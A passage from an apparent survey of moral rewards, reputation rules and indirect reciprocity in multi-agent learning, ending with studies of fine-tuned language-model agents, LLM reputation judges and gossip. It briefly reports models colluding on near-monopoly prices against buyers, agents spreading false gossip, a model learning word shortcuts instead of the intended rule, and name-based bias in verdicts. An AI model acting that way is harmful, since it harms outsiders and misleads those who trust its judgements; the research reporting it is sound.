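The labels also follow stern judging, so an agent gets the bonus exactly when its act earns it a good label. This reward is illustrative and appears not to have been tested in published work. It resembles the loyalty preference that Avataneo and colleagues studied, but it depends on the partner's reputation rather than the partner's current move.

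In the two-sided running example with m = 1.5, cooperating with a good partner gives up 1 in payoff but gains the bonus of 1.5, so it is better than defecting by 0.5 whatever the partner does. With a bad partner, defecting gains both the 1 and the bonus, so it is better than cooperating by 2.5.

Now suppose an agent, B, meets an exploiter with a bad name and then meets C, a cooperative agent in good standing. B and C learn from the same reward. The table gives B's game payoff over the two rounds, first under the deontological penalty of 5 with game payoff added, then under the stern-judging reward:

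| B's move against the exploiter | Penalty plus game payoff | Stern-judging reward |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Cooperates | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

With the penalty, C sees only that B's last move was a defection, so it defects and B gets 0. B would have earned 2 more by cooperating with the exploiter. With the stern-judging reward, B keeps its good reputation by defecting against the exploiter, so C cooperates. Including the bonuses, B's total reward is 7 if it punishes the exploiter and 1.5 if it doesn't.

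The stern-judging reward also ends the cycle of retaliation after an accident. If B defects against C by mistake, B becomes bad. In the next round, C defects against B but stays good because the defection is justified, while B cooperates and becomes good again. After that, both cooperate.

In theory, a bonus above 1 solves the problem of agreeing on how to respond to labels, which Anastassacos and colleagues' learners struggled with. Cooperating with a good partner is then better even in a single round, so an agent has reason to respect reputations even if others don't yet. The bonus also settles which label counts as good. A smaller bonus can still help agents that look ahead. If others already discriminate and reputations are always visible, cooperating is worthwhile when γ is above (c − m)/b, so a bonus of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 1/3 to 1/6. But no bonus of this kind helps agents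 agree on how to assign the labels, because stern judging is built into the reward.

The game payoff is still part of the reward, so agents that choose their partners would prefer good ones. With m = 1.5, a cooperative round with a good partner is worth 4.5, compared with 2.5 for mutual defection with a bad one. These agents would therefore not seek out defectors, as the deontological agents do.

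Selection should not favour exploiters in a population that already uses this reward. A rare agent that always defects gets 4 once and then 1 a round, while the others earn 3 a round. An agent that alternates between exploiting a partner and repairing its reputation gets 4 and 0 in turn, an average of 2. A large m also raises the reward for defecting against a cheat, so it doesn't lead agents to tolerate occasional cheating, unlike the bonuses for single encounters that Avataneo and colleagues studied. A selfish agent that looks far enough ahead would behave like the others and earn the same 3. Such agents could become more common by chance, but cooperation would continue as long as they kept looking ahead.

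Starting from a population of exploiters would be much harder. About half of them would have good reputations at any time, so a lone agent with the stern-judging reward would cooperate with half its partners and earn an average of 0.5, while the exploiters earned 1. Four of the leading eight rules avoid this problem because a bad agent that refuses to help a bad partner stays bad. Constant defectors then all end up with bad reputations, so an agent that follows the rule can avoid helping them.

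Any reward of this kind also needs more information than the original penalty. Judging whether a defection was justified requires knowing the partner's reputation at the time, which depends on how that partner had treated others, and so on back through the record. A marketplace could keep such a record and publish the labels, but a wrong label would change what its agents learn as well as whom they trust.

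## Errors and disagreements in judging other agents

The results on stern judging and the leading eight assume that each agent has one public label. Without a public record, each agent has to judge others from what it has seen or heard, so it will sometimes be wrong or disagree with other agents.

### Failed actions, misperceptions and disagreements

A cooperative agent can get a bad name in three ways:

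- In a *failed action*, the agent means to cooperate but doesn't, for example because a payment fails to go through.
- In a *misperception*, the agent cooperates but an observer records a defection.
- In a *disagreement*, two observers see the same act correctly but judge it differently, because only one of them thinks well of the recipient.

Observers can also miss an act altogether, a case that Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, examine.

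Failed actions are the easiest errors to repair. As Boyd and Mathew (2021) explain, an agent that knows it has erred can accept its partner's retaliation without defecting again, which restores cooperation. After a misperception, the two agents disagree about what happened, and neither thinks it has anything to make up for.

In a fixed pair, learners can recover from failed actions without reputations. Geng and colleagues found that Q-learners reliably learn *win-stay, lose-shift*, which means cooperating after both agents made the same move and defecting after they made different ones. If one agent defects by accident, both defect in the next round and cooperate in the round after that. This strategy is stable when γ is above c/(b − c), or 1/2 in the running example. The same rule makes an agent cooperate every other round with a partner that always defects, so the agent averages 0.5 a round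 while the defector averages 2.5. The defector still earns less than the 3 a round that each agent gets when both use win-stay, lose-shift.

The effect of a mistake also depends on whether it makes an agent look better or worse than it is. In Wei and colleagues' study of groups of three with public reputations, wrongly labelling agents as bad did about as much harm as failed actions, because a failed action does harm mainly by earning the agent a bad label. Wrongly labelling agents as good raised reputations overall but made defectors harder to identify.

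### How one mistake spreads

Under private assessment, each agent forms its own opinion of every other. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, show how a single mistake can spread among three agents that start out thinking well of each other:

1. B helps A, but C misperceives this as a refusal and decides that B is bad.
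2. C later meets B and refuses to help, as its rule requires with a bad recipient.
3. A and B still think well of B. To them, C has refused a good agent, so they both decide that C is bad.

C has followed its rule throughout and considers its refusal to help B justified, but any agent that thinks well of B will consider it unjustified. If A now refuses to help C, any agent that still thinks well of C will decide that A is bad.

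Simple standing limits the damage because helping always earns a good label, whatever the observer thinks of the recipient. Under stern judging, C would also condemn any agent that helped B, so when a donor meets B, some agent will judge it bad whether it helps or refuses.

### A worked example with 5% errors

Suppose every agent in a large population is a discriminator, uses the same rule and keeps its opinions private. One randomly chosen agent observes each act, so two agents' opinions of a third come from different evidence and are statistically independent. Observers assign the wrong label 5% of the time, and donors always do what they intend. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) gives a general formula for this case.

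Let p be the share of opinions that are good. Under stern judging, a donor gets a good label if it agrees with the observer about the recipient. Both think well of the recipient with probability p², and both think badly of it with probability (1 − p)². Without errors, the share of good opinions is steady when

$$p = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which has two solutions, p = 1 and p = 1/2. With an error rate e, the condition becomes

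$$p = e + (1-2e)\left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right]$$

The solutions are now 1/2 and (1 − e)/(1 − 2e). The second is greater than 1 whenever there are errors, so only 1/2 is a possible share. If all opinions start out good and change together, the share of good ones falls from 100% to 95%, then 86%, 74%, 60% and 52%. With a lower error rate, the share falls more slowly but still ends at 1/2.

Under simple standing, a donor earns a bad label only if it thinks badly of the recipient and the observer thinks well of it, which happens with probability p(1 − p). The condition is

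$$p = (1-e) - (1-2e)\,p(1-p)$$

At e = 0.05, this gives 0.9p² − 1.9p + 0.95 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is 0.813. The share of good opinions therefore settles at about 81%, and discriminators help each other at the same rate. Cutting the error rate to 1% raises the share to 91%.

### High cooperation can still be unstable

These shares show how often discriminators help each other, but not whether another type could earn more. The next table gives the payoff from one turn as donor and one as recipient when nearly everyone else is a discriminator. With full cooperation, this payoff would be 2.

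| Rule | Good opinions | Discriminator | Always helps | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 81% | 1.63 | 1.85 | 0.65 |
| Stern judging | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Image scoring | 50% | 1.00 | 1.85 | 0.15 |

Under stern judging, half of all observers think well of an agent whatever it does, so refusing to help gives it a higher payoff without hurting its reputation. Simple standing protects discriminators against exploiters, but not against unconditional cooperators, which never refuse to help a recipient that an observer thinks well of. If unconditional cooperators spread, exploiters can then spread too.

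Murase and Hilbe prove that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent, meaning that a donor's opinion of the recipient carries no information about an observer's opinion. To the observer, a donor that refuses selectively then looks the same as one that refuses at random. The donor's payoff is linear in how often it helps, so always helping or always refusing is at least as good as discriminating. If always helping and always refusing are equally good, every strategy earns the same payoff and any of them can spread by chance. The proof covers populations with at most two strategies.

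Independence is an extreme assumption, since several agents often observe the same event. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, every agent sees every act but makes its own errors in judging it. They compared all 16 rules that use only the donor's act and the recipient's reputation, with each agent helping those it thought well of.

Simple standing could be stable here. When the error rate e is small, the cooperation rate is about 1 − 2e, or 98% at a 1% error rate, compared with 91% when opinions are independent. At the running example's benefit-to-cost ratio of 3, simple standing is stable even with 10% errors. Agents that think well of everyone can invade at much higher ratios, and image scorers can invade at very low ones. Stern judging was never stable, however small the error rate. The only other stable rule that allowed any cooperation was *shunning*, which approves only of helping good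 recipients, and almost nobody helped under it.

### The leading eight with private opinions

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues got worse results for simple standing in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). They simulated 50 agents at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5. Each agent had a 90% chance of seeing any given act and misperceived 5% of the acts it saw. Agents could use one of the leading eight strategies, always cooperate, or always defect, and they tended to copy agents that earned more.

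| Leading-eight strategy | Share of time in use |
|---|---|
| Consistent standing | 89% |
| Unnamed strategy | 30% |
| Staying | 24% |
| Judging | 50%, but with no cooperation |
| Simple standing, stern judging and two others | under 1% each |

*Consistent standing* resembles stern judging, except that a bad agent that meets another bad agent can regain a good name only by helping it. Even this strategy rarely produced an average cooperation rate above 65%. Its users always recovered from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors built up in the meantime. Under four of the eight strategies, one disagreement could permanently split a population into two groups that thought badly of each other, even though everyone followed the same rule.

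Simple standing failed mainly because it could not displace defectors. It labels a defector good for refusing to help another defector. In a population split equally among agents using simple standing, agents that always cooperated and agents that always defected, the simple-standing agents judged 31% of the defectors good. When stern judging replaced simple standing, the stern-judging agents judged 50% of the defectors good, the same share as for everyone else.

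Fujimoto and Ohtsuki instead asked whether a few newcomers can invade a large population that already uses simple standing. Chance matters more among 50 agents than in a large population, and a strategy that resists invasion may still fail to return once defectors have taken over. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's result is more relevant to a market that starts with cooperative agents, while the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues are closer to a market that has to recover from widespread exploitation.

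### Shared records and gossip

A public record removes disagreement even if it is no more accurate than a private observer. Suppose a marketplace publishes one label per agent and gets 5% of its assessments wrong. Donors and observers read the same label, so a discriminator always does what the rule requires and has a good label 95% of the time. Under stern judging, the discriminator earns 1.90, while an agent that always helps earns 1.72 and one that always refuses earns 0.29. The same error rate therefore does much less damage than when opinions are independent.

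*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) shows exactly which rules are stable when reputations are public but assessments or actions are noisy. Its conditions reproduce the leading eight and extend to more general cases. But public reputations require everyone to trust whoever keeps the record, and if an agent is labelled wrongly, every partner sees the wrong label.

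Gossip can produce some of the same agreement without a central record. In Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin's *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation* (2023), agents form private opinions, then meet in random pairs and share what they think of a third agent. Opinions are independent without gossip, but they approach a single shared reputation as gossip continues, and cooperation becomes easier to sustain.

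In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learners whose own reputation is part of their reward. Each agent rates the behaviour it sees on a scale from −1 to 1, then averages its opinions with those of agents within a set distance. Wider sharing affected cooperation in both a group prisoner's dilemma and Harvest. In Harvest, sharing opinions also raised the agents' game payoffs and made them more peaceful. But averaging does not separate true reports from false ones, and Wu warns that agents may come to agree on an inaccurate opinion.

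### Judging from more than one act

Agents can also reduce disagreement by giving each act less weight. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaces good and bad labels with scores from −5 to 5. Observers add a point for an act that is good under the rule, subtract a point for one that is bad, and treat any score of 0 or more as good.

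In simulations otherwise like those of Hilbe and colleagues, cooperation rose to nearly 90% under consistent standing, staying and the unnamed strategy, and was still about 85% when agents misperceived 10% of acts. Simple standing and stern judging still failed, because agents with bad reputations could improve them by refusing to help each other. Schmid and colleagues call such rules gullible and conclude that a rule must not be gullible if it is to succeed when opinions are private.

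A longer scale was not always better, because identifying a defector takes longer. A longer scale may also let agents cheat some of the time. An agent that alternately helps and refuses good recipients can move between scores of 5 and 4 indefinitely. In the running example, it would earn 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 over two turns, compared with 2 for agents that always help good recipients. The main simulations could not show this because the only rivals were unconditional cooperators and defectors.

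*The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) tests a rule called "look twice, forgive once", in which each agent observes two of another agent's acts and thinks well of that agent if at least one was good. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 and with 2% errors in both action and assessment, the rule sustained over 99.8% cooperation, even under stern judging with private opinions. When agents looked only once, or required both acts to be good, constant defection was the only stable outcome under stern judging.

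If observers in the worked example look twice, an agent keeps its good reputation with probability 1 − (1 − a)², where a is the chance that an observer approves of a single act. With 5% errors and independent opinions, the share of good opinions under stern judging settles at 99.7%, compared with 50% when observers look only once. Discriminators earn 1.99, and agents that always help or always refuse earn no more.

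However, an agent that helps at random 85% of the time earns about 2.05, because observers overlook most of its refusals. Michel-Mata and colleagues also found that such partial cooperators can invade a population that uses only "look twice, forgive once". A mixture of tolerant and strict observers can keep them out. Under stern judging, a rare tolerant discriminator cannot invade a population of defectors, because many defectors have good reputations.

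When agents could choose how many acts to observe, they usually evolved to observe fewer than were available, even though observing more carried no penalty. Better-informed agents are more likely to think well of others, so agents that observe less can sometimes defect against them and still keep a good reputation.

### How much forgiveness is safe

Forgiveness repairs mistakes, but it also rewards exploiters. With a perfect public record, a lone agent that always refuses to help earns 3g over two turns if others help bad recipients with probability g. Cooperators earn 2, so the exploiter does better when g exceeds 2/3. In any donation game, this threshold is 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the recipient, so a smaller benefit relative to the cost leaves less room for forgiveness.

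Errors lower the limit slightly. The next table returns to simple standing with independent opinions and 5% errors, but now discriminators sometimes help recipients they think badly of:

| Chance of helping a bad recipient | Cooperation rate | Discriminator | Always helps | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 1.63 | 1.85 | 0.65 |
| 30% | 92% | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.22 |
| 60% | 97% | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
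| 80% | 99% | 1.98 | 1.97 | 2.46 |

Raising forgiveness from zero to 30% recovers more than half of the cooperation lost to errors, and exploiters still earn much less than the other two types. At 60% all three types earn the same, and beyond that exploiters earn the most. A designer who doesn't know the exact benefits and costs should therefore stay well below the limit. Forgiveness does not make discriminators stable here, because unconditional cooperators earn more than they do at every level below 60%.

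*Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021) compared two kinds of forgiveness, helping bad recipients and giving good labels to donors that the rule condemns. For the leading eight rules, forgiving labels always reduced cooperation, because observers forgave different donors and so disagreed more. Helping bad recipients sometimes raised cooperation slightly, since others could see the help, but the leading eight still failed to evolve.

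Forgiveness works better with image scoring, because an observer's label for the donor doesn't depend on its opinion of the recipient. Under Schmid's *Generous Scoring*, observers always approve of cooperation and forgive a defection with some probability. In the running example with 5% errors, forgiving with a probability of 63% raises the share of good opinions from 50% to 92.5%. Every strategy then earns 1.85, so a new strategy has no advantage, but it can still spread by chance.

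### What errors do to moral rewards

The kindness and utilitarian rewards do not depend on an agent's opinion of its partner, so misperceptions and disagreements do not change how the agents act. In the one-sided game, each agent in a population trained on either reward earns the full 2, while discriminators that use simple standing with independent opinions earn 1.63 each. But a lone exploiter earns 3 among these unconditional cooperators and only 0.65 among the discriminators.

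When rewards depend on the partner's conduct, errors in the reward signal do less harm than errors in what the agent sees. For example, suppose an agent receives the game payoff plus the deontological penalty of 5, and the system that computes the penalty misreads 5% of the partner's moves. The average penalty for defecting is then 4.75 after the partner has cooperated and 0.25 after it has defected. Defecting gains 1, so the agent still learns to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. But if the agent itself misreads a move, it acts on the mistake at once, and no amount of further training prevents that.

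The stern-judging reward is more vulnerable because it depends on an opinion. Suppose another agent awards the bonus m and agrees with the learner about any given partner with probability a. Cooperating with a partner that the learner thinks well of brings a bonus of ma on average, while defecting brings m(1 − a) plus 1 in payoff. Cooperating is therefore better in a single round only if

$$m(2a-1) > 1$$

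With m = 1.5, the two agents must agree at least 83% of the time. If they agree only half the time, as they do under stern judging with independent opinions, no bonus is large enough. The designer could compute the bonus from the learner's own opinion instead. The learner would then act as intended, but other agents would still see some of its refusals as unjustified.

A more lenient rule would reduce this problem. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* finds that, with private assessment, it is crucial that a good agent keeps its good name when it helps a bad one. Only four of the leading eight meet this condition, and only two of those, the unnamed strategy and staying, also avoid being gullible. Under staying, an agent's label doesn't change when it meets a bad partner.

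A matching reward would penalize defecting against good partners and neither reward nor penalize either move against bad ones. The deontological penalty combined with the game payoff already has this form, if the penalty depends on the partner's reputation instead of the partner's last move. The agent would still defect against partners it judges to be bad, but it could occasionally cooperate with one without losing a moral bonus or its good reputation.

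## Moral rewards and moral judgement in language-model agents

The small learners in the earlier experiments started with no tendency to cooperate or defect, so their rewards explain most of what they did. A language model has already learned from human writing, and its developers have usually trained it further to be helpful. A moral reward has to work with the tendencies the model already has from this training.

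### How models behave without a moral reward

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a *public goods game*, where players pay into a pool that grows and is then split equally among them. Each game came with a story in which defecting was wrong because it meant, for example, misreporting earnings to a business partner in breach of a contract. The prompt gave the models no goal, and the partner either always cooperated or always defected.

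The share of cooperative choices ranged from 7.9% to 76.3%. Every model cooperated more when the game included a moral story (GPT-4o's share rose from 20% to 68%) and less when a low payoff could end the game early.

Backmann and colleagues call this share a morality score, but it counts cooperating with a constant defector as moral. An agent that always cooperates scores 100%, while a perfect conditional cooperator scores only a little over 50%, because half of its partners are defectors. Their measure of how closely an agent follows its partner's last move helps distinguish these two agents. On this measure, an agent that never changes its move scores about 50%, and a perfect conditional cooperator scores 100%.

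| Model | Cooperative choices | Match with partner's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15% | 61% |
| Qwen-3-235B-A22B | 8% | 56% |

Together, the two columns imply that GPT-4o-mini cooperated with constant defectors roughly 74% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet roughly 30%. GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest morality score, was therefore also the easiest to exploit. All nine models now have successors, which may behave differently.

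### Adding a moral reward to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further so that its behaviour changes. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters, on the running example. The procedure had four steps:

1. A prompt gives the model the payoff table and both players' last moves, and asks which action would bring the highest score. It calls the moves "action1" and "action2", so that the model cannot simply repeat what it has read about the prisoner's dilemma.
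2. The model answers with one of the two names. Any other answer costs it 6.
3. The software computes a reward from the moves.
4. After a few rounds, PPO makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. A further penalty keeps the model close to its original state, so that it can still write normally.

The moral reward replaces the score that developers usually derive from human preferences. Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards: the game payoff, the utilitarian sum, the deontological penalty (now 3 instead of 5), and that penalty plus the game payoff. They trained each model for 1,000 episodes and repeated every experiment five times. In the main experiments, the partner played *tit for tat*, which copies the other player's last move.

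When its reward was the game payoff, the model learned to defect almost every time. Against this partner, steady cooperation would have earned it 3 points a round and steady defection only 1, so the training probably gave little weight to later rounds.

The utilitarian model learned to cooperate with its partner. The deontological model soon stopped defecting against cooperators. During training it also came to tend towards cooperation in general, although its reward is the same for either action after a partner defects.

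Combining the penalty with the game payoff also stopped the model from defecting against cooperators, but the model cooperated only about half the time overall. This is expected, because a penalty of 3, like the earlier penalty of 5, makes it best to copy the partner's last move. Two agents that copy each other from random starting moves cooperate half the time on average.

When two models trained against each other, the results were similar, though the utilitarian model and the one with the combined reward defected slightly more.

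Tennant and colleagues also tried to reverse selfish training. They trained models on the game payoff for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. The models cooperated more after the switch, but less than models trained on a moral reward from the start. In later tests the two groups played similarly, although the retrained models earned a smaller share of the available moral reward.

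### What carries over to other games

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four new games, with new names for the moves and a partner that moved at random. In all four games, the deontological models almost never defected after the partner had cooperated. They mostly defected after the partner had defected. The small deontological learners of 2023 had cooperated with everyone. The penalty permits either response to a defection, so the language model's tendency to retaliate must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from its original training. A designer could not count on another model to respond the same way.

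The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, regardless of its partner's moves or the payoffs. In one of the new games, mutual defection pays 4 each, mutual cooperation pays 1 each, and different moves pay nothing. Against a random partner, defecting gives an average combined payoff of 4 and cooperating gives 1, so a utilitarian should defect. The model cooperated anyway, because it had learned to cooperate out of habit rather than to raise the combined payoff.

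The deontological rule is easier to transfer because it requires the same conduct whatever the payoffs. But in the game just described, following it would leave two cooperating agents with a payoff of 1 each when they could have 4.

The utilitarian model also remains as easy to exploit as the small utilitarian learners were, since it keeps cooperating after its partner defects.

Other checks suggest that the models had partly learned which word to output. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the original names, the selfish model appeared highly moral because it kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperating. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table also made selfish models look more cooperative than moral ones. The transfer tests used new names, "action3" and "action4", but kept the original order, so a model could pass by treating the first name as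 the cooperative one.

The models made similar choices when the prompt described the payoffs in words instead of a table. When the prompt gave no payoffs, as in a choice between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to do it, their answers were closer to random, though the moral models still leaned towards cooperation. Selfish training also carried over, as models trained on the game payoff defected against cooperators more often than chance when the prompt mentioned only a game and the partner's last move.

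### Which games teach cooperation

*Pedagogical Games* (2026) trains models on moral rewards in purely numerical games, with no moral language, and then tests them in unrelated interactive environments. Harmful actions in these environments fell by up to 35%, but only after training on repeated public goods games whose difficulty suited the model's ability. Training on pairwise games of reciprocity did not transfer to these environments.

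This is a problem for teaching conditional cooperation, because in a basic public goods game, as in Cleanup, an agent can't withhold help from an exploiter without also withholding it from the other players. The games whose training effects transferred therefore give a model little practice in singling out exploiters. A fall in harmful actions is valuable in itself, but it doesn't show whether the model would keep helping a partner that cheats.

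Pairwise training may have failed to transfer because it is too easy. If a rule depends only on the partner's last move, a model can follow it by linking one word in the prompt to one word in its answer. Tennant and colleagues' results with swapped names suggest that their model did something like this. In a public goods game, by contrast, a model has to relate its own contribution to those of several others.

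One possible remedy is to train on public goods games in which players can also punish or exclude individual free-riders, but more training of this sort does not always help. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, taught agents through a series of increasingly complex games, and the agents' payoffs in a repeated public goods game with punishment fell by 27.4%. Letting agents talk worked better, at least in a four-player stag hunt, where a channel for one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%.

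### Training on reasons and on whole strategies

Another approach is to train a model's reasoning along with its choices. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B and 119 written dilemmas, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned through each dilemma from a utilitarian, a deontological and a virtue-based viewpoint, and An and Du used its conclusions as the correct answers for each theory.

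The model earned 3 points for choosing the action that fitted its target theory and lost 1 for choosing the other. It also earned a bonus of 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that An and Du associated with the theory, with this bonus capped at 2. Even with the full bonus, a wrong choice therefore earned only 1 point, less than any right choice.

An and Du tested the models on 50 new dilemmas with a prompt that mentioned no theory. The scores below show how strongly a model's choices favoured the target theory. A model's scores for the three theories add up to 1.

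| Target theory | Before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue | 0.586 | 0.586 |

An and Du attribute the lack of progress on virtue to the model's existing preference for it, but the scoring may also have contributed. They kept only two-action dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, so in most cases two theories must have favoured one action and the third the other. Where virtue and deontology agree, as they do about the wounded soldier, even a perfectly virtuous choice also raises the deontological score, which limits the virtue score. Utilitarian training would have an advantage if utilitarianism was usually the theory that disagreed with the other two.

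The figures are also somewhat inflated, because An and Du chose each model's best point in training using the same 50 dilemmas that produced the figures. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then declined. No dilemma included a partner that could respond, so a high utilitarian score doesn't measure how the model would cope with a partner that exploits it.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o to imitate worked answers. The 400 training examples used a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. Each answer showed the calculation of the best strategy for a selfish agent or, in a second version, for *homo moralis* with κ = 0.5. The table gives average cooperation rates over six sets of payoffs, with results from human players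 for comparison.

| Player | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, untuned | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, tuned to be selfish | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, tuned towards homo moralis | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The moral model cooperates conditionally. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a partly Kantian agent protects itself if it imagines others copying its whole strategy and not just its current move. But the untuned model also cooperated conditionally, so these averages are little evidence that the training caused this behavior.

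The effect of training is clearer when the payoffs change. In one version, mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while defecting against a cooperator gave the defector 90 and the cooperator 10. Since each player was equally likely to move first, they would average 50 each if the first mover always cooperated and the second always defected. The moral model's rate of cooperation after a cooperative first move fell to 32%, while the untuned model's stayed at 90%. The moral model had learned to respond to incentives, which in this case made it less cooperative.

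Prompting GPT-4o to be selfish or moral didn't have this effect. It cooperated often under both instructions, and its choices depended little on the payoffs. The selfish training was also imperfect, since the selfish model always cooperated when it moved first, even though it predicted that its partner would exploit it about half the time and it would have earned more by defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that the choice of training examples caused this.

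The models also set prices for two competing sellers. Here, cooperation between the sellers means collusion against buyers, so an agent that simply cooperates with whoever it meets can harm people outside the game. Under a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, untuned GPT-4o charged close to monopoly prices, while the moral model charged the least of the three models, though still more than the competitive price.

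### How models assign reputations

The stern-judging reward requires someone to decide who deserves a good reputation, and a marketplace could use a language model for this. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 prompts in which one person helps another or refuses to, and asked for a verdict of good or bad. All but one model generally approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing to help them.

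The models disagreed about how to treat people with bad reputations. Most approved of helping such people but differed on whether refusing was acceptable, which places these models between image scoring and simple standing. In most model families, newer and larger versions were closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 agents under these rules, at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5. With public reputations, cooperation was about 96% under rules close to stern judging, 75% under those close to simple standing and 51% under those close to image scoring. With private opinions, Llama 3.3 70B's rule went from producing the most cooperation to the least, with almost none, as the theory of private assessment predicts for stern judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule was close to image scoring and sustained moderate cooperation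 in both cases.

Telling language models to maximize cooperation can make their moral verdicts worse. When Pires and colleagues gave models this goal, all the models they tested moved towards image scoring, which gives a bad reputation to agents that punish exploiters. Image scoring may help when opinions are private, but with a public record it sustains much less cooperation than stern judging could. The verdicts of nearly all the models also varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested, so a marketplace that relied on them could treat people differently for the same conduct.

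Language models also have trouble with justified punishment in groups. Wei and colleagues examined how the models judge conduct in games with several players, and found that richer social information shifted them towards punishing by withholding help. But the models did not fully follow the rule that had sustained cooperation in such groups, so a marketplace couldn't count on them to apply it. The rule is to help when all the others are good and to stop when one is bad.

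### Gossip among self-interested models

Models can also build reputations by talking to each other. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, told agents to maximize their own long-term payoff in a donation game where no pair met twice. After each round, the recipient could post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no fixed end:

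| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

None of these agents had a moral reward. Gossip made helping worthwhile for a selfish agent that looked far enough ahead, meaning that its discount factor γ was at least c/b.

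Models that reason at length before answering followed these incentives most closely. When the game had a known last round, a selfish agent had no reason to cooperate, and the reasoning models mostly stopped helping, while some chat models kept helping. In Lu and colleagues' single-round games, the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini hardly ever cooperated. A more capable model may therefore be harder to exploit but also less willing to cooperate when its choices have no later consequences.

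The wording of the gossip also affected cooperation. When Zhu and colleagues replaced messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless they told the agents what the numbers meant, and several models did worse even then. Anastassacos and colleagues' small learners had the same difficulty agreeing on what a label meant, whereas language models already share a meaning for words such as "selfish".

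Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that always defected, and the others helped it less and less as news of its conduct spread. In another test, two defectors praised each other and spread false complaints about everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the defectors, partly because they checked the gossip against their own experience.

### Moral types in a simulated hunter-gatherer society

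*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents collected plants, hunted, shared food, robbed each other and had children, and could die out. A prompt gave each agent one of four moral types. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those with a similar concern for others, kin-focused agents about their families, and selfish agents only about themselves. Each run began with two agents of each type, and children inherited their parents' type.

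The table counts the runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps:

| Setting | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (8 runs) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food (4 runs) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk (4 runs) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types (4 runs) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Over all 20 runs, universal agents survived in 12, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. Kin-focused agents did best in the baseline, partly by accepting universal agents' help and spending what they saved on their own children.

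Zhou and colleagues argue that the difficulty of judging others determines which type does best. When agents couldn't see each other's types, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and turned them away. Universal agents helped everyone, so they didn't need to make this judgement. The explanation fits less well in the setting where agents had less time to talk. Judging was harder there too, but reciprocal agents survived in one more run than universal agents. Each of these settings had only four runs, so a difference of one or two runs could easily be chance.

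The universal agents' success does not contradict the rule that exploiters displace unconditional cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma, because this society was not one. Hunting in a team was safer and more successful, so cooperating often benefited the agent itself, as it does in a stag hunt. When food was scarce, some selfish agents also killed other selfish agents because they saw them as deadly rivals.

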